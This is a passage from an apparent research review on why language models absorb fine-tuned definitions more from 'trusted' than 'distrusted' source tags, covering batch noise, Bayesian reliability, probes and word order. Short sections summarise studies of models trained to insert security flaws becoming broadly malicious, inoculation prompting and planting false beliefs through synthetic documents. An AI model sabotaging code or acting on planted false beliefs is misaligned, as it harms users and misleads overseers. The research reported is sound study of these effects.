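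More seriously, larger batches lowered the model's performance on every subset of the data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say this makes the result "hard to conclusively attribute" to the implicit bias of SGD. If the model learns little from any definition, it cannot learn much more from one kind than from another.

Suppose guessing gives 30% accuracy, trusted definitions add 12 percentage points, and distrusted ones add 6. If a larger batch cuts all absorption to a third, the additions become 4 and 2. The gap falls from 6 points to 2, although the model still absorbs twice as much from definitions with the trusted tag. A model that trains badly may also fail to learn what distinguishes the tags, and then even the ratio would change for reasons unrelated to the variance penalty.

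Training until convergence does not remove the problem, since runs with different batch sizes can converge to solutions of different quality. Vyas and colleagues compared runs by the number of updates. When they trained on the same data for several epochs, large-batch runs lowered the loss faster at first but levelled off at a worse test loss, both in a language model and in image classifiers. This is evidence that noise can affect which solution multi-epoch training reaches, but they measured overall test loss, not alignment between particular texts.

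Cattaneo and Shigida tested their theory of Adam on a small Transformer that made many passes over its data and on a 280-million-parameter Llama model that made one pass over about 25 billion tokens. They varied how long Adam averages the squares of past gradients. With small batches, longer averaging mostly led to a lower validation loss and a flatter solution, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. With large batches, the pattern reversed. So for optimizers in Adam's family, changing the batch size does more than strengthen or weaken a single penalty, and the same may be true of Adafactor.

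Repeating the experiment with plain SGD would bring it closer to the theory. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD can compete with Adam on language models the size of GPT-2 if the batches are small and the momentum and gradient clipping are carefully tuned. But SGD's disadvantage depends on the batch size, so batch size would still be confounded with general performance.

### Full-batch training without the loss in performance

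An image experiment shows how much of the harm from large batches can come from poor optimization. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They started with ordinary SGD, switched to full batches while keeping all other settings the same, and then fixed the full-batch training one change at a time.

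| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Explicit penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient to keep a single update from moving the parameters too far. The explicit penalty is the one Smith and colleagues derived for SGD. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of 32 images, so it reproduced the implicit bias of small batches without their randomness.

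Full-batch training initially lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Longer training and clipping recovered more than 18 of those points before any replacement for SGD's implicit penalty was added. Adding the penalty and raising the learning rate recovered the rest, though the higher rate helped only when the penalty was present. If the tag experiment behaves similarly, most of the general fall in performance at large batch sizes has little to do with the variance penalty. A controlled version of the batch-size test could show whether the gap between the tags would return along with the performance or only once the penalty was added.

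An explicit penalty cannot always replace small batches. In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) proved that for some convex problems, which have no suboptimal local minima, SGD reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ on new data in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, while full-batch descent needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$. For an error of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 steps against 10,000. Adding a regularizer to the full-batch loss essentially does not help. These are worst-case problems, and they are far from language-model fine-tuning.

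### Transfer without minibatch noise

A network can carry what it learns from one text over to a related question without batch noise. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a very small transformer. The training data state where everyone lives but give the language of only some people. If Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul also lives in Paris, the network should infer that Raul speaks French, although no training text mentions his language.

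The network has one attention layer and no non-linear processing inside it. It scores each possible answer by adding a term for the person to a term for the relation ("lives in" or "speaks"). Huang and colleagues compared two ways of storing the person's term. The non-factorized network stores a separate number $W_{as}$ for each combination of answer $a$ and person $s$. The factorized network computes this number as the inner product of an answer vector and a person vector, $W_{as} = o_a \cdot v_s$. With long enough vectors, both networks can represent the same scores.

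The factorized and non-factorized networks nevertheless learn different solutions. Gradient flow, or full-batch gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, moves the non-factorized network towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). Training the factorized network favours a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which tends to be low when the columns repeat a few shared patterns.

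A table with two people is enough to show the difference. Its rows are Paris and French, its columns are Alice and Raul, and training has set three of the entries to 1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

The free entry $x$ is Raul's score for French. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so a network that minimizes it learns nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$ but falls to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, where Raul's column matches Alice's.

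The theorem covers many cities and people. Let $m_{\text{train}}$ be the number of people per city whose language appears in training, and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number whose language does not. If the correct answers in the training data beat all others by a margin of at least 1, then the minimum-nuclear-norm solution gives the correct language of each remaining person a margin of at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\}.$$

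In the non-factorized network, the margin over other languages is exactly zero. The theorem assumes that the attention weights are fixed. For the factorized network, it guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point of the norm problem, which may not be the best solution. But in an experiment with 20 cities, each with one training person and three test people, both networks reached zero training loss and only the factorized one also reached zero test loss.

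The factorized network also shows how gradients can become aligned without noise. With respect to Raul's vector, the gradient of his score for Paris is $o_{\text{Paris}}$ and the gradient of his score for French is $o_{\text{French}}$, so their inner product is $o_{\text{Paris}} \cdot o_{\text{French}}$. Fitting the statements about Alice moves both answer vectors towards $v_{\text{Alice}}$, which increases this product. An update on Raul's city then also raises his score for French. In the non-factorized network, the two scores depend on separate parameters, so the inner product of their person terms stays at zero.

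Huang and colleagues rely on an implicit bias of gradient descent that arises from the way the network multiplies its parameters together. They analyze gradient flow, where the penalty of Smith and colleagues is absent because there are no batches or finite steps. Their result therefore removes the argument that alignment must come from minibatch noise because nothing else could produce it. It does not explain the difference between the tags, because their model does not include sources and every fact transfers by the same rule.

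### Training for useful updates on purpose

In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) used a version of MAML to train Llama 3.2 1B directly for what Stage 1 seems to produce as a side effect. The model takes one training step on a passage, and the held-out example is a question about the passage, asked without it. The researchers used either a prompted model's answers or the correct answers as targets, with very similar results. The figures below are for training on the correct answers.

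On SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages, accuracy after one update rose from 47.3% to 58.6%. The model scored 87.7% with the passage in the prompt, so the training closed a little over a quarter of the gap. On a task of continuing Wikipedia text, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 37.2%, compared with 43.0% with prompting. Zhang and colleagues also limited the change in the starting parameters to rank one, so each weight matrix could change only by the product of one column and one row. This worked as well as changing all the parameters freely.

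The rank-one result makes it more plausible that Stage 1 could reach such a starting point, since a simple change to the parameters can be enough. Other results suggest that a general ability to learn from text is harder to obtain. Training on the Wikipedia task raised accuracy on SQuAD by less than one percentage point. The benefit also faded when the model had to learn several passages. The model trained for single passages scored 57.2% after an update on one passage and 39.6% after updates on sixteen, below the 42.6% of the model without this training. Training with sixteen passages at a time raised the score only to 46.6%.

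Stage 2 trains the model on 960 definitions, and the gap between the tags remains. The two results are compatible, because the definitions are much shorter than the passages and the tag effect requires only a difference between two kinds of text, not high accuracy on either. But together they make it less likely that Stage 1 teaches the model to learn better from text in general. A narrower change specific to the tags and the format of the definitions would be enough to produce the finding.

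More recent methods also train explicitly for useful updates. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) meta-learns starting parameters so that each document's gradient helps the model answer questions about that document. It then stores the gradients and applies the relevant ones when a question arrives. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) applies the same principle to a model's own attempts at a problem, training on them before the model gives its final answer. Stage 1 has no such explicit objective, so the success of these methods shows that useful starting points exist, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would find one.

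## How a model could infer whether a source is trustworthy

The latent-source account starts from the evidence that Stage 1 gives about each source's reliability. If one source's definitions always fitted the answers and another's never did, a careful reader would believe the first source's next definition and doubt the second's. A simple probabilistic model shows how strong that belief should be.

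### Reliability as an unobserved variable

Suppose each statement from a source $s$ is true with probability $r_s$, the source's reliability. This number is a latent variable because the data depend on it but never state it. The rest of the data show which of the source's past statements were true, and in Stage 1 the question-answer pairs provide this evidence.

Assume that every value of $r_s$ is equally likely at the start, which is a uniform prior. If $k$ of the source's $n$ statements agreed with the other data, Bayes' rule gives

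$$p(r_s \mid k, n) \propto r_s^{k}(1-r_s)^{n-k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_s \mid k, n] = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten consistent statements, the density is $11 r_s^{10}$ and the expected reliability is $\int_0^1 11 r_s^{11}\, dr_s = 11/12$. The expected reliability is 1/12 after ten inconsistent statements and 1/2 for an unseen source.

The expected reliability is also the probability that the source's next statement is true, so it sets the weight of a new statement. Call it $w$. If $d$ is a new definition and $a$ a possible answer to a question about its alias, then

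$$P(a \mid d) = w\, P(a \mid d \text{ true}) + (1-w)\, P(a \mid d \text{ false}).$$

Suppose the definition says that bgn is Darwin. If the definition is true, the answer to "What did bgn do?" is certainly "Scientist", and if it is false, the chance of that answer is 10%, as for any other person in the data. The probability of "Scientist" is then $0.1 + 0.9w$, where $w$ is the probability that the definition is true.

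| The source's record | Expected reliability | Probability of "Scientist" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consistent statements | 11/12 | 92.5% |
| None | 1/2 | 55% |
| Ten inconsistent statements | 1/12 | 17.5% |

Stage 1 has 1,000 definitions for each tag, so an ideal reasoner would end it with an expected reliability of 1,001/1,002 for one tag and 1/1,002 for the other. It would then give "Scientist" a probability of 99.9% under the first tag and 10.1% under the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured a far smaller gap. Poor recall of both kinds of definitions may explain part of the difference, but the model approximates this reasoner weakly at best.

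The probabilistic model is better at predicting the direction of the effect. In one experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags less reliable, so that a fraction $\alpha$ of trusted-tag definitions agreed with the answers and the same fraction of distrusted-tag definitions contradicted them. With $n$ definitions per tag, the difference in expected reliability is $(2\alpha - 1)\,n/(n+2)$, which is zero at $\alpha = 0.5$ and grows as $\alpha$ rises above that. The measured gap also grew with $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the language model did not distinguish between the tags.

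At $\alpha = 0.95$, however, the model was more likely to name the person in a trusted-tag definition that the answers contradicted than the person in a distrusted-tag definition that they supported. An ideal reasoner would do the opposite, because five answers about an alias are direct evidence of whether its definition is true and should outweigh the source's general record. The model seems to have relied on the tag instead.

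Having known answers to check sources against also makes the problem unusually easy. Often, sources disagree and nobody knows which statements are true. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) treats the truth of each fact and the quality of each source as latent variables and infers them together. A language model trained on web text would face this kind of problem, since none of its data is marked as correct.

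### Where the idea comes from

The idea that language models perform something like Bayesian inference comes from work on prompts. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, considered a model that has learned from documents with a hidden "concept" behind each one, such as the format of a short biography. To predict how a document continues, the model has to work out its concept. Given a prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the same ability leads it to "Polish". In their formula, the prediction averages over the possible concepts:

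$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The weight $w$ above plays the same role for a simpler latent variable. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept dominates the average as the prompt gains examples, if it is distinct enough from the others. The ratio of a wrong concept's weight to the right one's is proportional to $e^{n r_n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ is −0.5, ten examples cut that ratio to 0.7% of its starting value. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly. The model's parameters stay fixed while it reads the prompt.

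In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treated the writer of a text as the hidden variable. He claimed that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models predict next. He illustrated the claim with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no information about the authors. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author for 98% of new articles. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output was that type's propositions.

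A model can infer how reliable an author is. Andreas cites an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues on questions where the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Two prompts changed how often the answers were truthful, though neither contained the facts in question. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%.

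The persona account of truthfulness is the closest to the reliability model. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model groups them into a "persona". In the paper's synthetic data of arithmetic equations, each source has its own probability of using the correct meaning of each operator, which amounts to giving $r_s$ a separate value for each topic. With personas, a model can also judge a source on topics where the source has no record, by comparing it with similar sources. If a model has already learned such a grouping in pretraining, it may only need to assign each tag to a group in Stage 1, which would be much easier than learning a notion of reliability from scratch.

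In all three works, training gives the model the ability to infer the source, and the model makes the inference as it reads. Xie and colleagues, like Andreas, explain how a model with fixed parameters uses the text in its context. Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on truthful answers and found that it became more truthful on unrelated questions, but they did not examine whether it then learned more from some new documents than from others. None of the three works addresses how training updates are weighted.

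Models can be poor at weighing sources even when they are told how accurate a source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, telling them which option a predictor had chosen and how accurate the predictor was. With four options and errors spread evenly among them, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the chosen option by $3a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. A predictor with 25% accuracy should therefore have no effect on the model's answer, and one with 0% accuracy should rule out the option it chose. Both models moved substantially towards the chosen option in both cases, and a stated accuracy of 1% moved them more than one of 5%. Stating a source's reliability in a prompt is different from letting a model learn it from the source's record, but the result makes it less safe to assume that models discount bad sources as Bayes' rule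 requires.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies latent inference to training by treating each training example for an AI assistant as evidence about the character the assistant is playing. On this account, training a model to insert security flaws into code makes it more malicious in general because a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the same response is only evidence of following instructions, and the broad change does not occur. The effect of a training update therefore depends on the surrounding text. But the latent variable is the assistant's character rather than the reliability of a source, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

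### The objection

Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered a version of the latent-source account in which the model learns what the tags mean. Stage 1 might teach it that the trusted tag means something like "is" or "this statement is true", and the distrusted tag "is not" or "this statement is false". Stage 2 would then amount to training on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie". A model that interpreted both statements correctly would connect bgn with Darwin but have no reason to connect qwe with Curie.

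Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this "an insightful interpretation but not a principled explanation", mainly because neither stage's loss rewards the model for treating new definitions in this way. A model could know exactly what the tags mean and still lower its Stage 2 loss by learning only that one source writes "Darwin" after bgn and the other writes "Curie" after qwe, without accepting either claim. As the researchers write in their post, the meanings alone do not explain why the model would "change how it updates". They also doubt that anyone could have predicted the result from this interpretation alone.

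The objection applies equally to the Bayesian version. The weight $w$ is what a reasoner should give a statement, but gradient descent is a procedure for lowering a loss, so the explanation needs a further argument to connect the two.

The effect could still occur without a reward. No loss in Stage 2 rewards the model for applying trusted-tag definitions to questions, yet it does so to some extent, and networks generalize in many other ways that their training loss does not require. However, the tag-meaning interpretation lacks a mechanism by which the meaning of a tag could affect the content of an update.

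In a footnote, Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a small test of this interpretation. They skipped Stage 1 and fine-tuned the model only on Stage 2 definitions, replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not", which the model already knew from pretraining. The model absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" ones when the test questions asked who an alias was, but not when they asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived.

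The test shows that a difference in absorption can appear without fine-tuning on useful and useless definitions, as the tag-meaning interpretation predicts. But the effect is narrower than in the main experiment, where it also appeared on attribute questions. The test also doesn't control for length and frequency, which always differ between "is" and "is not" along with meaning. The main experiment uses new random tags for each seed, so their peculiarities average out. The result also doesn't rule out gradient alignment. In ordinary text, a sentence stating what something is helps to predict other sentences about it more than a sentence stating what it is not does. Pretraining could therefore have aligned the gradients for "is", as Stage 1 is supposed to do for the trusted tag.

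### How a tag's meaning could reach the update

A mechanism is available in the way networks compute gradients. Take one weight matrix $W$ in the model. At each position $t$ of a definition it receives an activation vector $h_t$ and returns $W h_t$. Let $\delta_t$ be the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the matrix is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t h_t^{\top}.$$

In a model like Pythia, the activations at each position depend on all earlier tokens. When the definition opens with a tag, the tag affects every later $h_t$, including those from which the model predicts the person's name. If Stage 1 has given the tag a meaning, that meaning can be part of $h_t$, and it then enters the gradient even if training doesn't reward the model for learning differently.

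Whether the difference matters for a question depends on the question's own activations. Let $u$ be the activation that reaches the same matrix while the model answers. With the earlier layers held fixed, one SGD step on the definition changes the matrix's output for the question by

$$-\eta \sum_t \delta_t\, (h_t \cdot u).$$

Suppose activations have two entries, one for the alias and one for whether the model is processing something true. Just before the name, the activation is (1, 1) in a trusted-tag definition and (1, −1) in a distrusted-tag one, and the question's activation is (1, 0.5). If $\delta_t$ is the same for both definitions, training on the trusted one changes the answer three times as much, because the inner products with the question's activation are 1.5 and 0.5. The model still learns both definitions equally fast as strings, because each activation has an inner product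 of 2 with itself, which is consistent with the nearly identical training losses in Stage 2.

Research on inoculation prompting shows that the meaning of earlier text can change what a model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes models fine-tuned on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples were preceded by "You always speak in Spanish" and this prompt was removed for testing, the model still often wrote in capitals but answered in English. In a separate experiment on insecure code, a placebo prompt closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the flaws in the code, and it failed to prevent the broader misbehaviour.

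Another of their experiments, like the tag experiment, had two rounds of training. The first taught a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". In the second, prompts that depended on this invented association could inoculate the model, but they did not inoculate a model that had not learned it.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained a Qwen model on malicious answers and measured how closely the gradient, the direction in which training pushed the model's activations, matched a direction associated with "evil" behaviour. When the answers followed neutral prompts, the average cosine similarity was 0.0145, so training pushed towards the trait. When they followed prompts that asked for evil behaviour, it was 0.0023, close to zero. In the trained models, neutral prompts left 95%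 of the trait in place, while the evil prompts reduced its score from about 92 to 32 out of 100.

This is direct evidence that the meaning of earlier text can alter a gradient. But when Grant and colleagues removed the component of the gradient along the evil direction during training, the prompts still protected the model. The protection therefore does not depend on the change they measured, which is only one of the prompts' effects on training.

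### What the reply still assumes

The inoculation results may also rest on a different mechanism from the one the tags need. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes inoculation as "explaining away". *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much an instruction $s$ raises the log-probability of a response $y$ to an input $x$:

$$A = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $C_s$ the context with the instruction and $C_0$ the neutral context. The higher $A$ is, the less remains for training to change. For example, if a response has a probability of 1% in the neutral context, 20% with the instruction and 40% in the training target, the gap in log-probability falls from 3.7 to 0.7.

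An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers more predictable, and Grant and colleagues confirmed that inoculation prompts lower the loss on the data they accompany. The distrusted tag doesn't similarly help the model predict that "Curie" follows qwe, since the loss on definitions is almost the same with either tag. So the tag's meaning would have to mainly change how far an update carries over to questions, rather than how much of the text remains to be learned. The inoculation experiments do not isolate that effect.

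The reply also assumes that Stage 1 trains the model to represent a tag's reliability in its activations. Tan and colleagues trained their model on the phrase "You are Alice" and the resulting behaviour in the same text. In Stage 1, a tag never occurs in the same text as a question, so the model has to connect them through the alias across separate examples. Training encourages this connection only insofar as it helps the model predict the names in definitions. Once the model has learned some answers about an alias, a trusted tag indicates that the name in the definition will fit them. A distrusted tag rules out the people who fit, which helps much less. A model that used this information should have a lower Stage 1 loss on definitions with trusted tags than on those with distrusted tags, at least before it memorises the names, but the loss curves show no visible difference. The model may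 therefore represent the tags' reliability only weakly, or it may have learned it in some other way.

A model can recognise that a text is unreliable and still absorb its claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that began with disclaimers stating that their contents were false. When asked directly, the models easily recognised the documents as false, but training on them still changed what the models believed. The disclaimers helped only with egregious falsehoods, whereas an instruction to pretend that the information was true did prevent the change. Explaining away could account for this difference if the instruction made the false claims more predictable and the disclaimers did not.

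Word order gives another reason to think the reply is incomplete. When a definition is ordered alias, name, tag, the model predicts the name before reading the tag, so the tag cannot affect the activations used for that prediction. With this order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no significant gap on questions about identity, which is consistent with the reply, but they still found a weaker gap on ordinary questions (*p* ≈ $5 \times 10^{-8}$). The tag can affect the update without the model having already read its meaning, because the model has to predict the tag. The loss on the tag sends a gradient back through the activations for the alias and the name, and that gradient differs between the two tags.

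The reply's largest assumption is that the update on a trusted-tag definition carries over *more* than the update on a distrusted-tag one. Any tag, even a meaningless one, changes the activations, which explains why the two updates differ but not why the trusted one carries over more. In the numerical example, it did so only because the question's activation had a positive second entry. If that entry were zero, both definitions would affect the answer equally, and if it were negative, the distrusted one would affect it more.

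The positive entry might come from pretraining, if a model represents answering a question and reading a reliable statement similarly. Stage 1 might also create it by adjusting the parameters so that trusted-tag definitions and questions share more of their activations. In that case, the reply overlaps with gradient alignment. For the matrix $W$, a pair of positions in the definition and the question contributes $(\delta \cdot \delta')(h \cdot u)$ to the inner product of their gradients, where $\delta'$ is the question's slope. When the slopes agree, more overlap between the activations improves gradient alignment. The latent-source account would then explain how alignment can depend on the tag and extend to new aliases, but would leave open why training produces it.

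## When the trust signal acts: while learning or while answering

Trust in a source could take effect either while the model learns (write-time) or while it answers (read-time). At write-time, the tag would change the update on a definition, so the model stores the entity more strongly or in a place where it is easier to retrieve for later questions. At read-time, the model would have stored both trusted and untrusted definitions and would favour the trusted ones.

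If the trust signal acts while the model is answering, the model does not need to learn differently from the two tags in Stage 2, which avoids the main objection to learned tag meanings.

### Selective retrieval

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their read-time hypothesis selective retrieval. It assumes that a language model keeps facts in its parameters, and it has three steps:

1. In Stage 1 the model stores both kinds of definition, each slightly differently, for instance because the tags are different strings.
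2. The Stage 1 questions teach the model to retrieve trusted-tag definitions more often, because those definitions help with the answers.
3. In Stage 2 the model stores each new definition in a similar place to the old ones with the same tag. When a question arrives, the retrieval habit from Stage 1 brings up the definition of bgn more readily than the definition of qwe.

Research on how models retrieve fine-tuned facts makes the third step plausible. Nief, Reber and colleagues (*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, 2025) fine-tuned four models, including Pythia-2.8B, on facts such as which actors appeared together in an invented film. They ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights switched in at chosen token positions. Switching them in at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, while switching them in everywhere else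 left accuracy near zero.

Nief and colleagues found that retrieval at the last token relied partly on attention weights that a model could learn from other facts of the same form, and partly on feed-forward weights specific to the facts being retrieved. What a model learned in Stage 1 about retrieving facts could therefore carry over to new aliases. The experiments did not vary the reliability of sources, so they do not show that a model can learn to retrieve facts selectively according to how reliable their source is.

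Selective retrieval could work in two ways. In the simpler one, tag lookup, the model recovers an alias's tag while reading the question and uses it to accept or reject the stored name. In the other, the retrieval mechanism matches the way the model stores trusted-tag definitions, and the model doesn't recover any tag.

### Probing for the tag

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a linear probe to look for the tag in the model's activations. After Stage 1 but before Stage 2, they recorded activations on test questions, which contain an alias but no tag, and trained logistic regression to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. A second probe predicted whether the alias had a definition. All the questions were of one type, all the aliases were three tokens long, and the test aliases were new to the probe. Guessing would score 50% on both tasks.

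Both probes failed on definitions in the standard order of tag, alias, entity, even though models trained on this order show the effect. The probes succeeded when the order was alias, tag, entity. The researchers conclude that the model is unlikely to work out an alias's tag when it answers. They also doubt that the model works out whether the definition was consistent with the answers, since the tag matched the truth of the definition perfectly in Stage 1. In his post, Krasheninnikov calls selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated".

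A failed linear probe is limited evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the information may be present in a form a linear probe cannot recover. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of all attempted probes as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent, but here the researchers tried only one kind of probe.

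Models can also use information that simple decoders miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the model even though linear decoders could not recover the answer. A small nonlinear network could recover it in five of those ten, and no decoder could in the other five. But the linear decoders relied largely on the model's own output weights, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their probe for the task, so the two sets of results are only loosely comparable.

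The second probe shows more directly that this method can miss an important difference. Trusted-tag definitions improve the model's answers to held-out questions, so its activations must differ somehow between aliases with such definitions and aliases with none, but the probe did not find the difference. This is probably because a definition moves the activations towards a particular person, and the direction varies with the person. Logistic regression stays near chance if two groups of activations have the same average and differ only in their spread.

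Tag lookup would probably be easier to detect, because the model would need a signal with the same meaning for every alias. The failed probe is therefore stronger evidence against tag lookup than against selective retrieval in general.

The sample was also small relative to the 2,560 entries in each Pythia-2.8B activation vector. Stage 1 has 1,000 aliases per tag, and the filters removed some of them. The probe worked for the other word order, so the sample was large enough to detect a strong signal, but perhaps not a weak one. The probe also covered only Stage 1 aliases. The model had trained on five answers about each of these, so it could often rely on the answers rather than the definition, which is all it has for a Stage 2 alias.

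Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a refined hypothesis that does not require the model to recover the tag. When answering, the model retrieves only from where it stores trusted-tag definitions, so for an alias with a distrusted definition or none, it retrieves random noise. They consider this plausible but find it unclear why the model "would not 'know' that it retrieved something random". If it did, a linear probe should be able to separate noise from a real definition. The point about averages partly answers this doubt, because noise and real names could both vary from alias to alias without any single direction separating them.

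### Six word orders

The probe's dependence on word order is part of a wider pattern. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the two-stage experiment with all six orders of tag, alias and entity, using 20 seeds. They measured the gap between the tags on four kinds of identity question and on ordinary questions.

| Order in the definition | Alias before entity? | Tag before entity? | Stage 2 gap, identity questions | Stage 2 gap, ordinary questions |
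|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, entity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, tag, entity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, entity, tag | Yes | No | Not significant | Weaker (*p* = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Tag, entity, alias | No | Yes | No | No |
| Entity, tag, alias | No | No | No | No |
| Entity, alias, tag | No | No | No | Apparent, but unusual |

On identity questions, the effect appears only when the entity comes last. This does not establish that the model must read the tag before the entity, because the reversal curse also affects the three orders in which the alias follows the entity.

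The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the facts gave the name first, the largest model produced the right description from the name in 50.0% of cases but never produced the name from the description. When the facts gave the description first, it produced the name in 96.7% of cases and the description in 0.1%. In the failing direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The same model could reverse a fact given in its prompt.

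In the tag experiment, every test question gives the alias and asks about the person. A definition that puts Darwin before bgn trains the model to predict the alias from the person, so it teaches the model little that the test can detect, whichever tag it carries. Accuracy on identity questions was very poor for all three orders that put the person first, so the lack of a gap between tags in those orders is not evidence about trust.

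With the order entity, alias, tag, scores on ordinary questions did not differ significantly between the tags after Stage 1 (*p* = 0.14), but a gap seemed to open in Stage 2. As it opened, scores fell both for distrusted aliases and for aliases that never appeared in training. These scores stayed flat for the other two reversed orders, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different mechanism for this one. Because scores fell even for the unseen aliases, the gap is poor evidence that the model absorbed more from trusted definitions.

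The informative comparison is between the two orders that end with the entity (tag-alias-entity and alias-tag-entity) and the order alias-entity-tag. The alias comes before the entity in all three, so the reversal curse does not interfere and only the tag's position changes.

### Why the tag's position matters

A left-to-right model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a tag after the entity is only another token to predict. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes such a model's training signal as "intrinsically directional" for this reason.

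Labels can help whether they come before or after a document. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on labelled web documents. With a web address or a fine-grained quality score before each document, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. With a coarse quality score after each document, which the model had to predict, it needed 80 billion. The fine-grained score helped more than the coarse one when placed before the document, and the coarse one helped more when placed after it, which suggests that labels in the two positions help in different ways.

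For the order alias, entity, tag, a short calculation isolates the tag's contribution. Let $A$ be the alias, $E$ the entity, and $T_+$ and $T_-$ the trusted and distrusted tags. Suppose both tags have the same number of tokens, so that the whole definition has $n$. The parts of the loss that concern $A$ and $E$ are then identical for the two tags and cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other:

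$$\nabla L(A,E,T_+) - \nabla L(A,E,T_-) = -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \log \frac{p_\theta(T_+ \mid A, E)}{p_\theta(T_- \mid A, E)}.$$

From the same starting parameters, the two updates differ only in how they change the prediction of the tag. They strengthen the prediction of Darwin from bgn equally. When the tag comes first, the prediction of the entity also depends on the tag, so that part of the gradient can differ too.

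The direction of training also explains the probe results. With the order alias, tag, entity, the model has to predict the tag right after the alias, so its activations at the alias should contain information about the tag whether or not the model uses it to answer. With the standard order, the model never has to predict the tag from the alias. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in masked words, which let the models recall facts in reverse with accuracies of 100%, 60.2% and 86.4% on three datasets. When they never masked the item that the reversed question asked for, so the models never had to predict it, all three accuracies fell to zero.

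Models that learn to cite their sources show a similar dependence on position. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents about invented people, each with an identifier. They then fine-tuned it to name the document behind an answer and tested it on documents left out of the fine-tuning. Attribution was poor when the identifier came at the start of each document. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first guess at the source was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, or 39.8% when the identifiers were random digits. A single identifier at the end also worked poorly. The researchers suggest that the model then learns to predict it from the whole document rather than from individual facts. This problem should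 not arise with definitions, which each contain only one fact.

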